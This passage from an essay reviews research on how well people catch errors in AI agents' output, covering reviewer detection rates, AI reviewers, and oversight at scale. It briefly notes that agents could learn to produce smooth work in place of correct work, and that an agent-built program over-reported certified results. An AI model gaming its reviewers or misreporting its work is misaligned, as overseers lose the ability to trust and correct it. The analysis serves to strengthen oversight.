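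| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Even with only 12 people per task, the difference between the extremes is too large to be chance. The Wilson interval is 1 to 35 percent for the class times and 47 to 91 percent for the bills. The 39 percent is an average over these six defects, so another six might have produced a very different figure. The class-time defect was a single wrong comparison, "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than".

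Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though only seven programmers were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed.

### Checks that could not expose the defect

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did at least one check of their own in addition to the automated checks. But the evidence they produced could have revealed the defect in only 35 tasks.

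Some sensible checks could not catch the mistake in the billing task. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose the missing refunds, and neither would asking the agent in general terms to check its code. Even a test with a cancelled charge would give the right result. A participant had to spot the mistake by reading the code or try something like a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

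The published counts make it possible to sort the 43 unfixed defects by cause:

| What happened | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| The participant never produced evidence of the defect | 34 |
| The evidence was there but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

About four-fifths of these failures resemble search failures in factory inspection, and only five resemble failures of judgement. The last row also means that participants recognised more defects than they fixed, about 45 percent compared with 39 percent.

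After their first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They made an extra check on about 92 percent of tasks in both rounds, but they recognised defects more often in the second. Their checks also seem to have become better targeted, although that change could be chance. One participant said the results made them suspect there might be a trap in the questions. Practice with the tasks may account for some of the gain. Reviewers at work also seldom learn about silent defects so quickly.

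A visible failure may also have briefly made people more careful. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When they did a task with correct code in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result only suggestive because the second group had six people. The counts also add up to one fewer than the study's total for silent defects after visible failures.

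### Whether reviewers know what they have missed

Participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in the code. Average confidence was only slightly lower on the task that one in twelve participants got right than on the task that nine in twelve got right. It also didn't fall significantly in the second round, even though participants had seen their earlier results.

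Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on the task where they fixed it. But they gave these ratings after each task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

The time people spent is similarly hard to interpret. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't. Longer checking probably helped them find more defects, but they must have spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the code.

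This experiment offers little help to employers who want to spot poor reviews by monitoring reviewers. Heart rate didn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and eye movements didn't do so reliably. People who fixed the defect spent 62 percent of their time not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who didn't fix it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures effort by keystrokes could therefore wrongly rate the better reviewers as idle.

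### Reviewing an agent's answers and steps

When an agent looks up prices on the web, the reviewer usually gets an answer and a trace (a record of the agent's steps, often with screenshots) rather than code that can be tested. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such traces to find errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

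In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These failure rates also depend on how often the agent went wrong, so they don't measure how often participants missed its errors.

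The decisive errors were small. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a trace that recorded three items added to the cart when there were only two.

The second study measured detection more directly by asking participants whether finished answers were correct. They used one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available. Participants identified 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. They did much better on correct answers, accepting 92, 83 and 100 percent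 respectively.

The checklist's lead may be due to the questions, which differed for each summary. Across all three summaries, people's accuracy was about 52 percent on wrong answers and 92 percent on correct ones. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, visit the right page and still misread it.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the checklist to the trace and highlighted the relevant passages. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. They used the ordinary trace for half of the answers and the new display for the rest. The table includes detection and false rejection rates calculated from the published averages.

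| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when a wrong answer was detected | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

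The new display saved time but didn't help people detect more errors. The small rise in correct verdicts came entirely from two fewer false rejections, a difference that could easily be chance.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so a manager could have sent the doubtful cases to someone else. That difference disappeared with the new display. People accepted only 11 wrong answers in each condition, so the comparison needs repeating with more people.

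One likely cause is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement that the trace recorded as met, even when the trace was wrong. The researchers chose this design because a real system would have only the agent's own account to work from.

These people might detect even less than 54 percent in everyday use. They could browse the web freely during the test, and many checked an answer by doing the whole task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in ordinary life. If they did, the agent would save them little work.

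A careful reader of the trace could, in principle, often find evidence of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In the other 28 percent, nothing in the trace contradicted it. The error typically entered in the first fifth of the run and caused a visible problem much later, so a reviewer who reads only the end would probably miss where it began. An AI model classified the runs and no human reviewers took part, so the study didn't measure how much of the available evidence people would notice.

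### How experienced developers do it

Experiments can make people behave unnaturally, so it also helps to ask professionals what they do at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day.

They kept control partly by reviewing finished code, but they also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. An experiment that gives people a finished result leaves out these earlier chances to prevent or catch errors.

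The developers found agents' code hard to review, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This works well for defects the tests cover but doesn't catch silent ones. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

These are accounts of what the 17 developers do, and nobody measured how many defects they caught. Twelve of them worked for the same company as the researchers. But a participant in the Python experiment described the same habit, so it isn't limited to this group.

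### Errors planted in medical papers

Agents also write long reports, which may contain errors in reasoning or method that no test can find. The largest experiments on how well experts check long documents come from medical journals and predate AI agents. Editors planted errors in papers and sent the papers to their usual reviewers.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each reviewer was sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent.

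*Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. These averages are therefore far more precise than any figure from the experiments with agents. The critique also reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the lowest average. A reviewer one standard deviation below that average would have found fewer than one of the nine errors, and a reviewer one above it would have found between four and five.

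Other trials had similar results. The *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 262 reviewers a manuscript with ten major errors. Reviewers missed two-thirds of the errors, and about 7 percent recommended publishing the manuscript. In an earlier trial at the *BMJ*, 221 reviewers returned reports on a paper with eight planted errors. The median reviewer found two, and nobody found more than five.

Reviewers do better when measured by whether they found any error in a paper. In the earlier *BMJ* trial, 84 percent found at least one. That may be enough when deciding whether to publish a paper with eight serious faults. It is much less reassuring for an agent's report with only one fault, because a reviewer who misses that fault has no others to find. Reviewers also varied in what they noticed. In all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers, they most often found a biased way of assigning patients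 to treatments. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejecting a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others.

Training helped reviewers detect errors only slightly better. The researchers trained some reviewers face to face, gave others a package to study by themselves, and compared both groups with one that had neither. Short training has worked better for factory inspectors, perhaps because it is easier to teach people to spot a scratch on a lens than a flaw in the design of a study.

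### Comparing the results

The table gives detection by error for the medical papers and by item for the rest.

| Task | Reviewers | Errors | Detection | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 36 people with at least basic Python | One silent defect per function | 39% fixed, from 8% to 75% by task | Not reported |
| Web research with three summaries (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 technology employees | Agent's own wrong answers | 39% to 65% | 0% to 17% |
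| Web research with two displays (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 technology employees | Agent's own wrong answers | 54% with either display | 8% and 0% |
| Medical papers (Schroter and colleagues) | 418 to 522 expert reviewers per paper | Nine planted major errors per paper | 29% to 33% of major errors | Not measured |
| Medical manuscript (*Annals of Emergency Medicine*) | Expert reviewers | Ten planted major errors | About a third of major errors | Not measured |
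| Medical paper (earlier *BMJ* trial) | 221 expert reviewers | Eight planted errors | Median of two errors (25%) | Not measured |

All of these averages are below the 80 percent that people often quote for factory inspectors, but well within the range that researchers have measured in industry. Without a false rejection rate, nobody can tell whether the people in the Python experiment were bad at telling correct code from faulty code or were too ready to accept the code.

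The high error rates in the studies of agents' work probably raised the share of errors that people caught, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. In the Python experiment, four of every six tasks began with faulty code, and half to two-thirds of the web answers were wrong. An agent worth using at work should fail far less often.

Other features of the experiments could have the opposite effect. The participants worked on unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and one said they would have checked more if the task had seemed serious. A professional who knows the product and has to deal with the consequences of a bug might do better. Nobody has measured how far these opposing effects cancel out.

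The tasks were also short, and a function that takes ten minutes to check is a poor stand-in for a change that affects dozens of files. The web answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. Newer agents may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be easier or harder for a person to spot.

Catching half of an agent's errors still has some value. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several earlier systems in which people and agents together did better than the agent alone.

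### More work than people can review

Each of these experiments gave the reviewer a handful of items, but at work the number depends on how fast agents produce them. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an analysis by Sarkar, who found that organisations using Cursor's coding agent merged 26 percent more changes into their software than organisations that didn't. If every change needs a human review and the changes are equally hard to read, those organisations have about a quarter more reviewing to do.

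Agents doing research can create a much larger review backlog. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months.

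They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they don't claim that everything is correct or new. This is encouraging, though the peer-review trials suggest that even experts reading carefully can overlook most of the serious errors in a paper. The evidence is stronger for the results that a computer has also checked step by step.

For scientists in general, checking seems to take some of the time AI saves, but usually not most of it. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The rest spent a quarter or less, which could mean that the output needed little checking or that they checked too little.

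Computers can take over some of the reviewing. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had taken 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Translating the proof into a formal language and checking it by computer took another 17 hours. Mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it later that month. Part of the reviewers' job was to confirm that the formal statement the computer had checked matched the claim in the report.

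## Using human review as the final check on an AI agent

Proof checkers and automated tests cover only part of what agents produce, so many organisations make a person's approval the last step before an agent's work takes effect. Research on factory inspection suggests that this step will let many errors through. The argument goes like this:

1. Trained inspectors who look at every item miss a sizable share of the defects.
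2. Reviewing an agent's work is the same kind of task: a search for anything wrong, then a judgement about what turns up.
3. So a human reviewer with no other safeguard will miss a sizable share of an agent's errors.

Decades of measurements support the claim about inspectors, although detection rates vary too much to predict a figure for reviewers. The analogy between inspecting and reviewing could fail, but the conclusion also rests on the recent experiments with agents, in which people missed between a third and two-thirds of silent defects and wrong answers on average. The analogy is useful mainly because it helps explain those misses and suggests remedies.

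### How reviewing differs from inspecting

See's inspectors knew which eight kinds of defect to look for, but nobody can write a complete list of the errors an agent might make. An agent may also leave something out, which gives the reviewer nothing to look at. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47 percent contained invented material and 3.45 percent had omissions. Even a summary containing only true statements can reverse the meaning of its source by leaving something out.

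Agents' errors can also look right to qualified people. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a lawyer who filed a document citing court cases that didn't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, and only the appeal court corrected the error. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a made-up citation looks just like a real one until someone checks it.

Sending work back to an agent creates more reviewing. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they have to re-read all the code after each correction, because the agent may have changed other parts too. The correction may also be superficial. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents that responded to a problem typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief that led to the problem.

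Unlike a vial inspector, someone reviewing an agent's work can run code on a new example, check a figure against its source, or restore the previous version if a change causes trouble. A well-chosen test can expose a hidden defect, although only about half of the participants' efforts in the Python experiment could have done so. Being able to undo a change reduces the harm from a missed error, but only if someone eventually notices it, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

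People also don't always use these advantages. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or skimmed its summary of the changes. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library, and so were least able to judge its work.

The analogy with human inspectors holds well for a reviewer who only reads an AI agent's result, but it is too pessimistic for one who runs good tests and checks claims against their sources.

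### What a given detection rate achieves

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and that every wrong output the reviewer catches comes back corrected.

| Detection rate | Wrong outputs left | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 39%, as for silent defects in the Python experiment | about 31 | 3% |
| 80% | 10 | 1% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 98% | 1 | 0.1% |

A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors leaves one in five, which may be good enough for internal drafts. If only one error in 1,000 is acceptable, the reviewer has to catch 98 percent, which is more than inspectors caught in most of the experiments. To confirm that rate, the reviewer would have to catch 149 planted errors without missing one.

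Reducing the errors before they reach the reviewer is usually more realistic. If automated tests removed 80 percent of them, the reviewer would have to catch only 90 percent of the rest. The remaining errors would probably be harder to find, though, because the tests would have removed the obvious ones.

### When output grows faster than reviewing time

A reviewer's detection rate also depends on how long they look. Under the random-search law, a reviewer who spends twice the mean search time τ on each output finds 86 percent of the errors. If the agent's output doubles but the reviewing hours don't, each output gets only τ. The table assumes that 5 percent of outputs are wrong and leaves out errors of judgement.

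| | Outputs | Time on each | Search detection | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 2τ | 86% | 6.8 |
| Output doubles, same reviewing hours | 2,000 | τ | 63% | 36.8 |
| Output doubles, reviewing hours double | 2,000 | 2τ | 86% | 13.5 |

With the same reviewing hours, escapes rise more than fivefold, because there are twice as many errors and each is 2.7 times as likely to get through. If the hours also double, escapes still double. To hold escapes at 6.8, the organisation would need about 2.7 times the original hours. A better agent could keep them at that level without extra hours, but its error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent.

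Reviewers could instead read only the riskier half of the outputs and spend 2τ on each. If that half contained 90 percent of the errors, about 22 would escape. If the sorting were no better than chance, 57 would escape, more than if reviewers hurried through everything. Reading half catches more errors than reading everything only if that half contains more than 73 percent of them.

Companies seem to be running short of reviewing time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers, where the number of code changes outgrew the capacity to review them. The company kept up by routing work around human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed stable, which is encouraging, but this measure misses errors that developers didn't notice.

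*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for other changes. Hastier reviews could explain the drop, but so could longer changes or code with fewer obvious faults.

Some teams already choose what to review by type of change. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merged some work without review did so for 25 percent of agents' bug fixes and 69 percent of their changes to tests. Unreviewed tests are a risk even though customers never run them, because reviewers may trust code that passes its tests, and one bad test can hide defects in all the code it covers.

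Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built a program to certify results for 289 mathematical models, and at first reported 269 certified results. A later audit, also by agents, found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the results passed a recheck.

### When checking is worth the time

If agents make few enough errors, checking their work costs more than it saves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the break-even point from the same search law:

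break-even error rate = κ / (c − R).

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there (τ in the search law), c is the time an escaped error costs someone later, and R is the time it takes to repair an error caught in review. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and an escape costs 10 hours, the break-even rate is 5 / 590, or about 0.85 percent. An agent that is wrong less often than that isn't worth checking. For an agent with a higher error rate q, the best checking time is

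κ × ln(q / break-even rate).

That is about 9 minutes per output when 5 percent of outputs are wrong and 16 minutes when 20 percent are. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for the best time per casting, with minutes in place of dollars.

In this model, as long as checking is worthwhile, a reviewer who spends the best amount of time on it lets 0.85 percent of all outputs through with an error, however good or bad the agent is. That percentage falls if errors become quicker to find, but a better agent only saves reviewing time.

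This result depends on the reviewer recognising every error they find. If the reviewer, like the casting inspector, wrongly accepts 8 percent of those errors, escapes are about 1.2 percent of outputs when the agent is wrong 5 percent of the time and 2.4 percent when it is wrong 20 percent of the time. In that case, a better agent does reduce escapes. The model also leaves out false rejections.

Lijo's most useful result is that a reviewer loses more time by overestimating an agent's reliability than by underestimating it. If the agent is wrong more than 8.5 percent of the time, a reviewer who thinks it is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per output but lets through ten times as many errors, for a net loss of about 34 minutes. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake loses only 7 minutes. Someone who doesn't know an agent's error rate should therefore guess high. To show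 with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.85 percent, a reviewer would have to check 352 outputs without finding an error.

All of this comes from a model by one independent author, Lijo, who tested it on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer, a Claude model, checked figures in short briefs against company filings. In one test, 30 percent of the draft briefs contained a wrong figure. No wrong figures got through when the instructions gave the true rate, but when they gave it as 3 percent, 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. That supports the warning about trust, at least for this reviewer. But the reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, rather than varying the amount as the formula recommends, so the formula is best used for rough planning.

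### Adding an AI reviewer

AI reviewers can read everything an agent produces, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they can replace human inspection of code. It proposes requiring several independent AI reviewers to agree before a change is merged.

Some results suggest that AI reviewers can find many of the bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on known bugs, half of which human reviewers had caught before the code was merged. The best AI reviewer found 80 percent of the bugs people had caught and 64 percent of the bugs that came to light only after merging. The benchmark's figure of 82 percent for people and AI together is less informative than the 64 percent, because it follows partly from the half-and-half split and so doesn't predict how well a real team would do. However, the AI reviewer did up to 25.5 percent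 worse on code from the researchers' own company.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reported much less encouraging results and also measured false rejections. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong pieces of code and 1,090 correct ones. The lenient models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. No model's detection rate exceeded its false rejection rate by more than 15 percentage points, compared with 75 points for the vial inspector. The models differed mostly in how readily they rejected code (their criterion, in signal detection theory), and all of them were poor at telling wrong code from correct code (low discriminability).

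Whether an AI reviewer catches a bug also depends on the knowledge needed to recognise it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), detection of planted bugs ranged from 0 to 100 percent and was lowest for bugs that only someone familiar with the business would recognise. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, and in all five runs the AI reviewer flagged something else and marked the function correct. The paper recommends writing tests from the specification in advance, but its own tests targeted the exact bugs that had been planted, which nobody would know beforehand in practice.

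Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. With an average correlation of 0.21 between errors, ten judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), which is the same arithmetic as Deming's for inspectors.

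Using the best models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Agreement between agents is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though one of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt more confident when two agents gave similar reports.

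An AI reviewer can make work worse if it is allowed to rewrite it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested two models as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. Review helped when Codex GPT-5.5 had written the code but not when Claude Opus 4.7 had, and some reviews replaced working code with code that failed. It is safer to have the AI reviewer point out possible errors and leave the changes to someone else.

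People still catch things that AI reviewers miss. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of 139 cases, a person raised a substantive concern that the AI review had missed. For now, AI review makes most sense as an extra pass before human review, especially if the AI reviewer and the agent come from different developers.

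### Setting up the review

Most of these steps adapt methods from factory inspection. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on people who review agents' work.

1. **Choose what people review.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and keeping human review for those that are irreversible, unusual or have a large impact. The agent shouldn't be able to carry out these actions before a person approves them. Experts should also check a random sample of everything else, as Gusev and Bernal Neira propose for research that AI reviewers have accepted.

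2. **Say what to look for.** Before the agent starts, someone should write down what the result must contain, so that omissions become noticeable. The reviewer also needs a list of the agent's past errors.

3. **Make the evidence quick to check.** Each figure should link to the passage it came from, and each code change should come with a test that the reviewer can rerun. The evidence has to come from the original source, because an agent's own account of its work can repeat its mistake.

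4. **Fix the time per output.** A trial with planted errors shows how detection changes with time. If each output needs 10 minutes, a reviewer with six hours a day can handle 36. When more arrive, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing the work down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

5. **Keep planting errors.** Reviewers shouldn't know when to expect them, and someone has to remove any that they miss. The agent's real past mistakes make the best material, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. Planted errors also make real ones seem less rare, which may help reviewers find them.

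6. **Record false rejections.** Some of the test outputs should be correct. If 5 percent of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors and rejects 10 percent of the good work sends back 40 outputs for good reason and 95 for none. Reviewers who keep getting good work back to re-read will have less time for the rest.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that when a reviewer misses planted errors, this should be treated as a sign that they need a break, different work or more training. It also warns that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers may be tempted to use for performance ratings. Reviewers worried about their ratings could protect them by rejecting anything doubtful, which is another reason to count false rejections.

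### Whether a person should still decide

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and also need to oversee agents while the agents are working. They add that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires.

The experiments support the claim about outputs, but even a check that catches only half of the errors is worth having. Watching agents as they work is also difficult, because they produce logs faster than people can read them. The developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched in real time. Waiting for a rare mistake among routine steps also resembles the tasks in which people's vigilance declines.

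Mitchell and colleagues recognise these difficulties, and many of their remedies would improve the review of finished work too. For example, reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the task without AI to keep up their skills. Their paper draws on research from other fields and doesn't test the remedies on people overseeing agents.

They consider the objection that better-behaved agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that developers may train agents on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents could learn to produce smooth work instead of correct work.

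The best reasons for keeping a human decision are that a person can refuse an unwise action even when the agent has prepared it correctly, and can answer for the outcome. These reasons have little to do with catching errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends leaving the verdict with a named person. Gusev and Bernal Neira think agents may come to review some kinds of research as well as people do, but would still hold a person or institution responsible for acting on the review.

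These are good reasons to require a person's approval, but they don't turn that approval into evidence that the work is correct. A team that drops a test because someone will review the code anyway may lose the only check that would have caught a silent defect.

At the largest scale, people see almost none of the agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff review about 50 agent runs a week for safety, estimated at less than 0.01 percent of agent activity. AI monitors have to find the rest of the problems and pass them on to people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore proposes planting flaws in the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. A test of the reviewers alone would miss every error that the monitors failed to pass on.
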